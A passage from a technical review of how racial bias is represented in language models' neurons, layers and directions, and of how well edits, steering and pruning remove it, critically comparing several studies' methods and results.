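where k was 5, 10 or 20. This is much stronger than switching a neuron off. With k = 5, an activation of 6 becomes −30, so a neuron that had been adding to the "Asian" signal now subtracts five times as much.

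| Model | Most common error | Number of cases | Total errors | Corrected with k = 5 | Neurons on the direct list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | White patient labelled Asian | 27 | 36 | 100% | 7 |
| Mistral-7B | White patient labelled Black | 16 | 21 | 75% | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | White patient labelled Asian | 395 | 413 | about 80% | 3 |

Hu and colleagues don't state how many cases each percentage is based on, but the percentages are consistent with counting only the most common errors. For Mistral, 75% would be 12 of 16. So the results for Qwen and Mistral seem to be based on 27 and 16 cases, and only Llama's on a large number. If the researchers changed every neuron on the direct list, they corrected about 300 of Llama's answers by changing three of its roughly 458,000 neurons.

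Changing the direct neurons removed the original wrong answer in every case, whereas changing the indirect ones left some errors in place. The researchers suggest that several parts of the network support indirect cues and can compensate for one another. A simpler explanation is that the direct neurons promote the words the model has to choose between. The lists also differ in length in Mistral, where the direct list for Black patients has five neurons and the indirect list has only one of those five.

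These corrections are weaker evidence about the cause of the errors than they appear. In Llama, the average activation of the direct Asian neurons was already negative (−0.59) when the model mislabelled White patients as Asian, so the neurons were already pushing against the wrong answer and the intervention made them push harder. This shows that a strong enough push against "Asian" can change the answer, but not that these neurons caused the error. In Mistral, the direct Black neurons were more active for White patients mislabelled as Black (0.89) than for Black patients labelled correctly (−0.07). But they were almost as active for White patients labelled correctly (0.82), so their activity hardly distinguishes errors from correct answers for White patients. The prompt lists all three racial labels, which may affect these neurons whatever the note contains.

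The test was also easier to pass because it covered only patients whom the model had mislabelled. If the model labels a White patient "Asian" and an intervention blocks that answer, only "White" and "Black" remain, and the model may choose correctly without understanding the note any better. The same intervention might make it mislabel patients who are Asian, but Hu and colleagues report no check for this and no comparison with randomly chosen neurons. When the intervention was strengthened to k = 20, 63% of Qwen's answers were no longer one of the three options, and larger values of k moved Mistral's answers increasingly towards "Asian", which was also wrong.

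The task is a further limitation. Mislabelling a Russian speaker as Asian is a mistake about race, but it is not the kind of racial bias that a paired test measures, where a decision changes with the patient's race. Neurons in the last layers that promote the word "Asian" are bound to matter when the answer is a racial label, but they may have no effect when the model judges whether a patient is at risk of depression.

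Llama's errors illustrate how a model can contain most of the information it needs for a better answer and still not use it. The probe on its final layer identified the right group for 80% of sentences with indirect clues, yet the model itself labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian.

### How far the neuron lists support distribution

The search covered only the last four layers, so it could not have shown that race is distributed across layers. Its method also favours late neurons, because an early neuron can affect race information through output that a later layer transforms, and the early neuron's output vector may then not resemble the final direction.

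Nor does the length of the lists measure how many neurons carry race. A ranking has a top 20 whether the information is in five neurons or fifty thousand. Cosine similarity also ignores how active a neuron is. The MLP layer's output is the sum of all its neurons' output vectors, each multiplied by its activation, so the amount it adds along a race direction u of length 1 is

amount added = a₁(v₁ · u) + a₂(v₂ · u) + ... + aₙ(vₙ · u)

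Suppose two neurons have output vectors of length 1. One has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the race direction but an activation of only 0.1, so it contributes 0.05. The other has a similarity of 0.05 and an activation of 4, so it contributes 0.2. Ranking by cosine similarity would put the first neuron far ahead, although the second contributes four times as much. A better measure of distribution would sort neurons by their contributions and count how many supply, say, 80% of the total.

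Much of the variety in the lists also comes from different concepts sharing a racial label. A neuron for Chinese surnames and a neuron for Japan both fall under "Asian", but they represent different things, unlike the neurons in the four-neuron example, which each carried part of the same signal. Each concept could be perfectly localised, but someone who wants to remove all racial information would still have to deal with both.

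Two findings do support the idea that information about race is distributed across neurons. Qwen has three neurons whose top words are nearly all forms of "black", and so does Mistral, so editing any one of them would leave near-duplicates in place. The probe also found a direction for Latino texts in Mistral's final residual stream, corresponding to words such as "Mexico" and "Colombia", but Hu and colleagues list no neuron recognisably about Latinos among the best-aligned ones in that model's last four layers. Either many neurons each contribute a little or the information comes from earlier layers.

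A few neurons could change the answers even if thousands of others normally write along the same direction, because a large enough push along that direction can change an answer. To show that race is localised in a few neurons, researchers would have to set those neurons to a neutral value and find that the model can no longer use race.

### Where other studies find bias

In *BIASEDIT*, a paper mainly about a method for editing a model's weights, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025) also traced race and gender bias in the same model, GPT-2-medium. They used pairs of sentences such as "Girls tend to be more soft than boys" and "Girls tend to be more determined than boys", and measured the gap between the model's log-probabilities for the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped versions. They then added random noise to the word for the group ("girls"), which shrank the gap, and restored the original activations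 one at a time. The more of the gap an activation brought back, the more it contributed to the bias.

Averaged over 500 examples, MLP layers contributed much more than attention in layers 0 to 5 for gender and in layers 0 to 10 for race. This direct comparison fits the patching results that suggest race takes up more layers than gender. But it comes from a single model that was already six years old, and the researchers don't test whether the difference between the two ranges is larger than chance. They also found bias in the upper layers, where the token just before the stereotyped word ("more" in the example) had a strong effect.

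Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026), in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, found bias neurons mostly near the end of the model. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-4B and Olmo-3-7B in English, Chinese, German and Filipino. Their seven types of bias did not include race; the closest was nationality. They had the models fill in the blank in sentences such as "[___] are always too sensitive about things" and compared the probabilities of "Women" and "Men". To score a neuron, they raised its activation in small steps from zero to its normal value and added up the effects on the gap between the two probabilities.

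Setting the selected neurons to zero reduced bias by 85% in Llama, 26% in Olmo and 22% in Gemma, although accuracy on general questions also fell. In Llama, most of the highest-scoring neurons were in layers 31 and 32, the last two. The neurons for nationality followed the overall pattern closely, while those for disability were noticeably more common in early layers. Gamboa and colleagues note in their review that earlier studies of attention heads also mostly point to late layers. One of these, by Yang, Duan and colleagues (2025), found that the most biased heads for both race and gender in BERT, an older type of language model, were in the last layer.

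| Study | What the model had to produce | Where the effect appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | The name of a race | Last four layers, the only ones searched |
| Gamboa and colleagues | The name of a group | Mostly the last two layers in Llama |
| Xu and colleagues | A description of a group already named | Early layers at the group's name, upper layers just before the description |

The studies may disagree less than their conclusions suggest. When a model has to name a group, neurons that promote group names directly affect the answer, and these neurons are likely to be in the last layers. When the text already names the group, early layers process the name and later layers use the result to choose the next word. The tracing in GPT-2 found both of these stages. If this explanation is right, where race appears within a model depends on which token the researcher looks at and what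 the model has to produce. No study has yet tested the explanation by running both kinds of task on the same model with the same method.

A high score at some layer is also a poor guide to where an edit will work best. Xu and colleagues traced bias most strongly to early MLP layers, but found that editing the last few layers did less damage to the models' general language ability, and chose those layers for their main results. Hase and colleagues similarly found that the measured location of a fact hardly helps predict where to edit it.

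### Superposition and its limits

Superposition would explain why some neurons respond to both "native" and "energy", or to both "Kenya" and a programming abbreviation. A layer with n neurons has at most n perpendicular directions, so if a model represents more than n concepts there, some of their directions must overlap.

Suppose a layer with two neurons has to represent three concepts, A, B and C. It can use the directions A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87), which point to the corners of a triangle. When only A is present, the activation is (1, 0). Its projection is 1 on A and −0.5 on both B and C. If the model ignores negative values, it correctly detects only A.

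The drawback of superposition is that concepts can partly cancel each other out when they occur together. If A and B are both present, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and its projections on A and B are each only about 0.5. Superposition therefore works best for concepts that are rarely present at the same time, and a model that reads billions of sentences about different subjects has many such concepts.

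Overlap also means that editing one neuron affects several concepts. Setting the first neuron to zero deletes A completely and also cuts the reading for B from 1 to about 0.76. A researcher who measured only A would not notice the change in B.

Superposition can explain why race is spread across neurons, but it applies to every concept in the model, so it cannot by itself explain why race would be spread more widely than gender. Any such gap would have to come from a difference between the two attributes, possibly how often they occur. A concept present in most sentences would constantly interfere with any concept that shared its neurons, so training should tend to give it more space of its own. If gender is such a concept and race is not, superposition could spread race more widely than gender, but nobody has measured whether it does.

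### What could make race different from gender

One possible explanation is that English marks gender far more often than race. Hai and Li's formula describes how this affects a probe's accuracy, but not whether it affects where a model stores the information. Filipino offers a rough check, because its pronouns do not mark gender. Gamboa and colleagues had only gender and sexuality data for most of their Filipino analysis, and Llama's bias neurons for Filipino matched the general late-layer pattern least. This result would fit the idea that frequent marking concentrates gender information. But German, which marks gender more heavily than English, also matched the pattern less well than English and Chinese did. The researchers instead point to the amount of training data in each language, which is smallest for Filipino.

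Having more racial categories should increase the number of dimensions that race takes up, but it is less clear why it should increase the number of layers. Nationality is a counterexample in *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, and Gamboa and colleagues provide further evidence, having found nationality bias concentrated in the last layers of Llama.

Another difference is the number of proxies. *Write It Like You See It* (Adam, Yang and colleagues, 2022) removed explicit mentions of race from clinical notes and found that models could still identify patients' race, while human experts could not do so accurately. The models evidently picked up something subtle, and probably not a single word.

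Dialect is a proxy for race that can appear throughout a text. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six models with 14 billion to 70 billion parameters on tweets in African American English, a variety with its own consistent grammar. A model may link the dialect to racial identity, though the study does not treat one as a stand-in for the other, since not everyone who uses the dialect is Black and many Black people do not use it. The researchers had another model translate each tweet into Standard American English and back. They kept only tweets that received the same sentiment label before and after the round trip, which excludes many cases where translation had changed the meaning. For 13% to 48% of these tweets, depending on the model, the Standard American English version received a different label from the original.

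The researchers also measured how strongly the models preferred standard continuations of a text, and compared four kinds of dialect features:

- auxiliaries, such as "finna" for "going to"
- markers of habitual action, as in "he be working"
- words before the main verb, as in "she done finished"
- sentence structures, such as "ain't nobody"

The preference appeared with all four kinds of marker in all six models and was strongest for sentence structure. Removing any one marker would therefore leave many others.

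The effect was not confined to one layer either. To reduce the preference, the researchers in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* added a dialect direction to the residual stream, either at the layer that tracing had ranked highest or at the top four. Intervening on one layer achieved about 80% of the four-layer reduction in Phi-4, but almost none of it in Llama-3.1-70B. The comparison is not exact because they tuned the strength of each intervention separately, but it is evidence that dialect information can be distributed over layers in one model and nearly localised in another.

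Even so, race can have many proxies without a model storing it in many places. Gender has proxies too, and the "prostate" patches suggest that OLMo-7B converts them into one shared representation. If race is more distributed, the reason may be that its proxies are not combined in the same way. They also carry more information of their own. Many tasks unrelated to race require distinguishing Haiti from Nigeria, for example, so it is useful for a model to represent them separately.

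Stereotypes may also vary more from subject to subject for race than for gender. A model may associate different things with Black patients than with Black musicians or job applicants, and Hu and colleagues' lists include neurons for Harlem, slavery and the tropics, which suggests several separate sets of associations. But gender stereotypes also vary by subject, and none of these studies measured which vary more.

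Finally, some of the gap may come from measurement. On StereoSet, the collection of sentences that Xu and colleagues used for the tracing, all four of their models preferred stereotyped sentences more often for gender than for race before any editing. Llama-3-8B did so 72% of the time for gender and 65% for race, where 50% would mean no preference. On a second collection, CrowS-Pairs, Gemma-2B and Mistral-7B showed the stronger bias for race, but GPT-2-medium, the model they traced, again showed it for gender. A weaker effect is harder to trace because random variation between examples obscures its location. Race could then look more spread out even if the model stored both attributes in the same way.

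An experiment could separate these explanations by training small models on artificial text. The text would describe people with an invented attribute, and the researchers would change one property of that attribute at a time:

| Explanation | Current status | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Gender is marked more often | Shown to affect probes; conjecture for location | How many sentences mark the attribute |
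| Race has more categories | Partly tested; nationality counts against it as a full explanation | The number of groups, from two to ten |
| Race has more proxies | The proxies are well documented; their effect on location is conjecture | The number of different clues, with the total number of mentions fixed |
| Racial stereotypes vary more by subject | Conjecture | Whether a group has the same associations in every subject |
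| Racial bias is weaker and so harder to trace | Conjecture; whether it is weaker depends on the model and the test sentences | The strength of the associations |

In each model, the researchers would count how many neurons and layers supply 80% of the signal. Because such small models might not behave like large ones, they would then repeat the gender and race comparisons in existing models, using two groups for each attribute, equally frequent labels and biases of similar size. If race still took up more neurons and layers, then frequency of mention, number of categories and strength of bias could not fully explain the difference, and the proxies and the stereotypes would be the most likely remaining causes.

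## Does one representation of race serve every task?

If racial stereotypes vary from subject to subject, a correction developed for one task could fail on another. Two studies from 2025 have results that seem to conflict. The subspace that Nguyen and Tan used to correct admissions decisions mostly stopped working when they changed the prompt. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) computed race directions from short invented scenarios and used them to remove most of the bias from decisions about real résumés.

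### Learning a subspace from the model's decisions

Nguyen and Tan used distributed alignment search, which looks for a subspace whose contents affect the model's answer in the same way as the applicant's name does. It uses pairs of prompts, a target and a source. In one example, the target describes Gustavo, who is applying to the University of Michigan with a grade average of 3.69 out of 4, seven clubs and three strong recommendation letters. The source describes Mei, who is applying to Harvard with an average of 1.73, two clubs and no letters. Gemma rejects Gustavo, but accepts him if his name is changed to Mei and his qualifications stay the same.

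The method tries to produce that second answer without touching the text:

1. The model processes both prompts, and the researchers save the residual stream at the same layer and token in each.
2. They split each activation into a part inside a candidate subspace and a part outside it.
3. They build a new activation from the target's outside part and the source's inside part.
4. The model finishes processing the target prompt with the new activation.
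5. An optimiser adjusts the subspace so that the answer comes closer to the one the model gave after the name change.

Suppose activations had only two coordinates and the candidate subspace was the first coordinate. If Gustavo's activation were (−1, 5) and Mei's were (2, −3), swapping Mei's first coordinate into Gustavo's activation would give (2, 5).

Subspaces rarely line up with single coordinates, so the method first learns a rotation of the whole activation space. The version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) also learns how many of the rotated coordinates to include. Nguyen and Tan cite that paper's training set-up but fixed the number at 500 for Gemma and 1,000 for LLaMA. Training minimises the cross-entropy, which here is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. If the correct answer is "Yes", the loss is 0.22 when a swap gives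 "Yes" a probability of 0.8, and 2.30 when the probability is 0.1.

The researchers then measured interchange accuracy, the share of new pairs for which the swap led to the same decision as changing the name. They balanced the pairs so that a useless subspace would score about 50%. In Gemma, accuracy at the last token rose from about 54% at layer 5 to 85% at layer 10 for admissions, and peaked at 84% at layer 12 for hiring. The best result in LLaMA was only 72%, or 74% according to the paper's appendix.

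### What the BiasScore counts

To measure bias, Nguyen and Tan gave each set of qualifications a name from each of the four racial groups and recorded "Yes" as 1 and "No" as 0. Their measure is

BiasScore = 100 × the average, over all profiles, of the standard deviation of the four decisions

If the decisions for one profile are 1, 1, 0 and 0, their standard deviation is 0.5 and the profile scores 50, the maximum. Decisions of 1, 0, 0 and 0 score 43.3, and four identical decisions score 0. Gemma's BiasScore for admissions was 13.54, so the decision depended on the name for between 27% and 31% of profiles.

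Like a flip rate, the score includes changes that favour no group consistently. LLaMA scored 14.20, slightly higher than Gemma, although its acceptance rates for the four groups differed by at most 5.5 points, compared with up to 12.25 points for Gemma.

Telling the models not to discriminate did not help. One such instruction raised Gemma's BiasScore to 19.60, and others made it reject every applicant. Nguyen and Tan had more success with race averaging, which replaces the part of each activation inside the race subspace with its average over applicants. This cut Gemma's BiasScore for admissions to 5.75 and raised its overall acceptance rate by 5 points, but it also reversed the gap between White and Black applicants. Gemma's acceptance rate fell from 62% to 57.5% for White applicants and rose from 49.75% to 62.75% for Black applicants.

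Deleting the subspace did even better in admissions, with a BiasScore of 2.60. But in hiring, deletion made Gemma reject everyone, while averaging cut the score from 8.55 to 5.31. Averaging may be safer because it leaves typical values in the subspace, whereas deletion sets a quarter of the activation's dimensions to zero.

The results for LLaMA were worse. Averaging reduced its BiasScore in admissions from 14.20 to 9.58 but increased it in hiring from 26.79 to 37.84. In hiring, LLaMA's acceptance rate fell from 83% to 19.75% for Asian applicants and rose from 50% to 84.5% for White applicants.

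### Using the subspace on other prompts

Nguyen and Tan then applied subspaces learned in one setting to another. They compared race averaging with two controls: averaging the whole activation, and deleting a random 500-dimensional subspace. The table gives Gemma's BiasScores, and its last column gives the change in acceptance rate after race averaging.

| Learned on → used on | Original | Race averaged | Whole activation averaged | Random subspace deleted | Change in acceptance (points) |
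|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions → hiring | 7.28 | 2.67 | 20.67 | 3.95 | +4.25 |
| Hiring → admissions | 11.91 | 8.32 | 10.87 | 13.32 | +0.38 |
| Paragraph → list | 9.50 | 3.11 | 15.19 | 6.52 | −37.19 |
| List → paragraph | 10.94 | 6.44 | 7.31 | 11.99 | +2.06 |
| Race implied by name → stated | 22.32 | 4.83 | 5.05 | 23.03 | +20.50 |
| Race stated → implied by name | 12.04 | 4.41 | 20.71 | 17.36 | +12.44 |

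When the intervention developed for admissions was applied to hiring, all four groups had acceptance rates between 69% and 71%. But deleting a random subspace also lowered the BiasScore, to 3.95, with little change in the acceptance rate, so much of the improvement may not depend on having found the model's representation of race.

With the list, the low BiasScore is misleading because Gemma's acceptance rate fell from 41% to below 4%, and a model that rejects everyone has a BiasScore of 0. The two prompts also differ in more than format, the change that Nguyen and Tan describe as seemingly innocuous. The paragraph prompt gave the university's acceptance rate as 1% and told the model to be "very selective", while the list prompt gave a rate of 20% and told it to "consider carefully". The failure may therefore have more to do with these instructions than with the bullet points.

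When the prompt stated the applicant's race, Gemma showed a different kind of bias, accepting only 18.75% of White applicants, compared with 57% of Black and 70.75% of Latino applicants. Race averaging greatly reduced the BiasScore, but so did averaging the whole activation, so Nguyen and Tan did not count this as a success for the subspace.

A correction learned from stated race worked much better than either control on decisions based on names, although it also raised the acceptance rate by 12 points. If the model used two unrelated representations, transfer should fail in both directions. The representation used when race is stated may include most of what the model uses for names, plus something that names do not trigger. In LLaMA, nothing transferred in any setting tested.

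### Does the subspace contain race or the decision?

The optimiser receives only yes-or-no answers, so it might find a subspace that stores the decision, but such a subspace would often fail the test. Suppose the model adds a qualifications score to a name score and accepts anyone whose total is above 0. Gustavo gets 0.5 for his qualifications and −1 for his name, a total of −0.5. Mei gets −3 and +1, a total of −2. With Mei's name, Gustavo would get 1.5 and be accepted. Swapping only the name scores gives this result, but swapping the totals gives Gustavo −2, so he is still rejected.

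As a control, Nguyen and Tan swapped the whole activation at the last token, which carries the source's qualifications as well as the name. In Gemma's admissions decisions, swapping only the subspace was more accurate for all 20 universities, which is good evidence that the subspace contains something more specific than the decision. But in the hiring task, swapping the whole activation or a random subspace was at least as accurate for some of the 40 jobs.

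The subspace may still contain something simpler than race. In the example, the name score only measures how much a name helps the applicant. Gemma favoured White and Asian names over Black and Latino ones, so a single score could do well on the test without distinguishing White names from Asian ones. It would also be specific to the task, since a name that helps in one setting may hurt in another. Ahsan and colleagues checked their patches by prompting the model for the patient's race, but Nguyen and Tan report no such check.

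Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe another problem: a swap can change the answer through a pathway that the model does not normally use. They illustrate it with a network that has three hidden units and simply copies its input:

hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = x

In ordinary use, only the third unit affects the output. The first has no effect on it, and the second could have an effect but is always 0. Suppose we take the direction halfway between the first two units and replace its value in a run with input 1 with its value from a run with input 5. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output for input 5, although the direction does not include the third unit, which normally carries the information.

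The same effect appears in GPT-2 Small, on sentences where the model must identify which of two people received something. Swapping one direction in an MLP layer removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the correct name, even though swapping the whole layer did not reduce it at all. Removing the part of the direction that could not affect the layer's output lowered the figure to 13.5%.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defend the method, which some of them had developed. They point out that the third unit in the toy network also fails the check, even though it obviously carries the information. With the same correction applied to that unit's direction, swapping in an input of 5 gives an output of only 1.8. They also note that the suspicious direction in GPT-2 changed just 4.2% of the model's answers, which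 they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that the model's preference is the better measure, because several components may each supply part of a signal.

The dispute matters less for Nguyen and Tan because they swapped parts of the residual stream, an approach Makelov and colleagues consider less prone to the problem. In Makelov and colleagues' own test, a residual-stream direction changed 74.8% of answers, or 63.1% after the correction.

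Still, the toy network shows why an edit that removes bias may not have removed the right information. Deleting the misleading direction from (x, 0, x) leaves (x/2, −x/2, x). The output is then 0 for every input, because the second unit now cancels the third, which still carries x. If another prompt led the model to give the third unit half as much weight, the output would be −x/2, reversing any bias. Something like this could explain why LLaMA's hiring bias reversed, but nobody has tested it.

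One of Nguyen and Tan's controls makes the question harder to dismiss. Averaging Gemma's whole activation at layer 10 includes averaging the race subspace, so it should remove at least as much race information as averaging the subspace alone. Yet it only reduced the BiasScore for admissions from 13.54 to 11.94, while averaging the subspace alone reduced it to 5.75. This may be because each batch contained applicants of only one race, in which case the average would still carry that race. The paper does not describe how the batches were made up. If they were mixed, later layers must have copied race from the name again, and the subspace edit must have done something other than just remove race information.

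### Moving every activation to a midpoint

Karvonen and Marks computed their directions from an existing set of invented scenarios, without training them on decisions. Each scenario is about a paragraph long, and in it someone has to make a decision about a person, such as whether to hire them or give them credit. For each layer, they took the difference between the average activations for the Black and White versions of the scenarios, over all tokens. They divided each coordinate of the difference by its standard deviation, so that coordinates with very large values would not dominate, and scaled the result to length 1 to get the direction u.

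They then applied affine concept editing, which sets the projection on u to a neutral value b:

b = (projection of the Black average + projection of the White average) / 2

edited activation = a − (a · u − b) u

If the two averages project to 2 and −1, then b is 0.5. An activation with a projection of 3 loses 2.5 times u, and one with a projection of −4 gains 4.5 times u, so both projections become 0.5. Everything perpendicular to u is unchanged. The researchers did this for race and gender together, at every token and in every layer.

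The intervention uses the midpoint between the two groups' average projections because setting the projection to 0 badly damaged the Gemma-3 models, which then often failed to give a valid answer. Zero is not necessarily neutral. If the averages were 12 and 9, setting every projection to 0 would change the activations much more than setting it to 10.5.

Karvonen and Marks tested four open models with 12 to 27 billion parameters on real information technology résumés. When the prompt included realistic details about the employer, the models recommended Black candidates for interviews up to 11 points more often than White candidates with the same résumé. After the edit, the gap was usually under 1 point and always under 2.5.

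The edit also worked when the résumé had no name and only college signalled race. These résumés listed membership of an alumni network at either a historically Black institution (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory). The colleges also differ in other ways, such as prestige and region. But the race direction came from texts that did not use these colleges as a signal, so the edit's success suggests that the models were responding at least partly to race.

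The intervention reduced accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many academic subjects, by 0.10 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.48 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.11 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.71 for Gemma-3 12B. With the realistic prompts, Gemma-3 12B also recommended 67% of candidates instead of 53.5%. That increase is too large to come from correcting bias alone, which Karvonen and Marks consider the main cause of such shifts. If two groups are the same size, closing even a 15-point gap by raising the lower group's rate would increase the average by only 7.5 points, and this model's average rose by 13.5.

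### Why the two results differ

The obvious explanation is that the two edits covered different amounts of the model. Nguyen and Tan edited the last token at one layer, so later layers could still copy race from the name. Karvonen and Marks also edited the name, at every layer, so later heads that read the race direction there would get the same neutral value for every candidate. Nguyen and Tan had expected their subspace to transfer partly because earlier research had stopped models from refusing requests in many contexts by deleting one direction, but that research too had edited every layer and token.

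This probably helps explain why so little bias was left in the résumé study, but it does not explain Nguyen and Tan's failures very well. With the list prompt, the edited Gemma rejected almost everyone, whereas it would have kept its old bias if information about race had re-entered after layer 11. In LLaMA's hiring decisions, the edit reversed the bias. Both results look like the effects of an edit that changed too much or changed the wrong thing.

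The studies differ in several other ways that could matter:

| | Nguyen and Tan | Karvonen and Marks |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 2 and 3 billion parameters | 12 to 27 billion parameters |
| Dimensions edited | 500 or 1,000 | One for race, one for gender |
| Learned from | Decisions on one prompt template per task | Average activations over varied scenarios |
| Racial groups | Asian, Black, Latino, White | Black, White |
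| Original bias | Gemma favoured White and Asian names, LLaMA mostly Asian names | All models favoured Black candidates |
| Measure | Any difference between four decisions | Average gap between two groups |

The collapse with the list most likely happened because the subspace has so many dimensions. It takes up a quarter of Gemma's activation, so it can hold much besides race, and training on a single template does not penalise including other information. If the model uses some of that information to judge applicants when the profile is a list, averaging it would make the applicants harder to tell apart. A single direction can hold much less unrelated information, but it would also miss more of race if race takes up several dimensions. A study with only two groups could not detect that.

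A small gap in acceptance rates is not enough to establish that an edit has worked. With the list, the gap between Gemma's acceptance rates for White and Black applicants fell from 7 points to 1.5. This would count as nearly unbiased by the résumé study's standard, although the model had become useless. The résumé study's own results do not have this problem, since acceptance rates there changed by at most 13.5 points.

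Karvonen and Marks tested their edit only on yes-or-no decisions about a person, not on a diagnosis or a written assessment. Within those decisions, their directions carried over from short invented texts to long real résumés, and from names to colleges. The most informative next step would be to apply their edit to Gemma 2B with Nguyen and Tan's prompts, first everywhere and then only at the last token of one layer. If the narrower edit also worked with the list, coverage would not be the explanation.

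### Evidence from 2026

There seems to be no direct replication of either study, but newer papers test parts of the explanation. The difference in the direction of the bias may be related to training. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared ten models before and after post-training, the stage in which developers train a model to follow instructions and social norms. Post-training made the advantage of Black job candidates about five times as large. In Olmo-3-32B, post-training had almost no effect on the role of race in early layers and the greatest effect in the last layer, so an edit in the middle of the model might come too early to prevent it. However, Nguyen and Tan's models had also been post-trained, so post-training alone cannot explain why Gemma 2B favoured White applicants.

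*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) studied mortgage decisions by Gemma-3-12B, one of the models from the résumé study. The model approved 27.3% of applicants with White names and 27.1% of otherwise identical applicants with Black names. The researchers calculated the average difference between the two groups' last-token activations at each layer, then added multiples of it to the model's activations as it processed individual applications. Adding 40 times the difference in layers 18 to 24 turned almost all of 32 approvals for applicants with White names into denials. Adding differences between names of the same race had much less effect. Steering in late layers had almost no effect.

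Differences taken from layers 40 to 46 worked even better when added at layer 24. The one from layer 46 reversed all 32 approvals at a multiple of only 10. The model therefore seems to use related directions for race in its middle and late layers. The late differences are also much longer vectors, so adding the same multiple changes the activations more, which may explain some of their advantage.

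Steering affected some racial groups more than others, and the pattern varied between models. In Gemma-3-12B, moving the representations of rejected Black applicants towards the White average turned few rejections into approvals. In Qwen2.5-14B, steering had its largest effect on decisions about Black applicants. A direction that represents race in both models can influence their decisions differently, so researchers would have to test a correction separately in each.

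Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) test transfer between tasks most directly, in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*. They computed one race vector at one layer of each model, from sentences in African American English and in the standard English associated with White Americans. They used it to measure how strongly race affects decisions in simulated criminal trials, medical exam questions and Nguyen and Tan's admissions task. They present their method as working across tasks where Nguyen and Tan's subspace did not. If so, an edit can transfer between tasks without covering every layer.

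The evidence that one representation of race works across tasks is weaker than it sounds. In admissions and medicine, most models had gaps below 1 point, so there was little for the vector to detect. The clear effects came from the trials, where the defendants' statements were new sentences from the same collections used to build the dialect vector. A better check used a second vector, from a dataset in which people wrote prompts both as themselves and as someone of another race. In Llama-3.1-8B, the sensitivity of convictions to race was 3.21 with the dialect vector and 2.69 with the second vector. In Ministral-8B, the corresponding figures were 6.61 and 6.39. In both models, moving towards the Black end led to more convictions.

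Stating the defendant's race had the opposite effect. Llama-3.1-8B convicted defendants described as Black 14.44 points less often than those described as White, and the other three models also convicted them less often. Perhaps post-training has made models respond cautiously when a prompt mentions race outright, and a vector computed from writing style does not trigger this caution. That would also fit Nguyen and Tan's difficulty in moving from names to stated race.

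Cyberey and colleagues also compared the two vectors directly. The vectors' cosine similarity was 0.84 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.70 in Qwen2.5-7B, 0.68 in Ministral-8B and 0.58 in Saul-7B, a legal model for which the two vectors came from different layers. Unrelated vectors with thousands of dimensions would have a cosine similarity close to 0, so the two datasets led to overlapping representations of race.

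Research on other concepts suggests that such numbers may not reliably predict transfer. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) used different prompt templates to compute vectors that make a model carry out a simple task. Cosine similarity explained at most 1.1 percentage points of the variation in how well a vector worked with another template, beyond what the task explained. In one Llama model, 4,616 pairs of vectors had a similarity above 0.80 but transferred with an accuracy below 40%. Conversely, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found similarities as low as 0.07 between vectors computed from the same data with different types of prompt, although these vectors tended to work well on the same datasets.

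Partial overlap is also more useful for steering than for removing race. A vector that points roughly the right way can still push decisions in the expected direction. But if two race vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.84, deleting the first vector's direction leaves √(1 − 0.84²), or 54%, of the second's length. At 0.70, it leaves 71%. If a model uses overlapping representations of race in two tasks, a direction learned in one could therefore reveal bias in the other, but deleting that direction could leave more than half of the signal in place.

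## Does switching off neurons or attention heads remove racial bias?

Pruning, which switches off whole neurons or attention heads, is simpler than editing a direction. It removes everything those components contribute, whether or not it relates to race. In *Breaking Down Bias*, Ma, Salinas and colleagues (2025) pruned Llama-3-8B-Instruct and removed nearly all of its bias on the prompts they had used to select the neurons. Pruning neurons selected in other contexts removed much less. They concluded that racial bias is only partly a general concept inside the model and is otherwise specific to each context. That may be true, but their experiment could have given the same result if the bias were identical in every context.

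### Choosing what to switch off

The main prompts asked what initial offer to make to a seller with a name like Jamal Washington or Hunter Becker for an item such as a car or a piano. Ma and colleagues used 64 names and collected 100 answers for each. They tried 30 products and kept the ten with the largest gaps in offers. The model suggested lower offers for sellers with Black-associated names.

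To score a neuron, they multiplied its activation by the weights that carry it forward and added up the results over all tokens. Their "neurons" include units in the attention part of a layer as well as in the MLP. To score an attention head, they took the largest attention weight that any later token placed on the name, since a head with a high weight copies a lot of information from there. They averaged the scores over each group's names, ranked the components, and selected:

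- neurons in the top 40% for Black-associated names but not in the top 35% for white-associated names
- heads in the top 40 for Black-associated names but not in the top 5 for white-associated names

They then set the selected neurons' activations to zero. For heads, they zeroed the values that the head would have copied.

Their measure of bias is the standardised mean difference (SMD), which divides the gap between the two groups' average answers by the typical spread of answers within a group:

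SMD = (average for Black names − average for white names) / pooled standard deviation

If the average offers are $441 and $500 and the standard deviation is $100, the SMD is −0.59, which equals the model's average SMD before pruning.

Ma and colleagues pruned three sets of components for each purchase prompt. The first was selected using that prompt alone. The second contained only components selected on all nine other purchase prompts. The third contained only those selected on all nine prompts from other contexts, which asked about hourly rates for services, weekly hours for activities, and the share of income to save.

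| Where the pruned components came from | SMD after pruning neurons | SMD after pruning heads |
|---|---|---|
| No pruning | −0.59 | −0.59 |
| Same prompt | +0.07 | −0.17 |
| Other purchase prompts | −0.20 | −0.31 |
| Other contexts | −0.37 | −0.57 |

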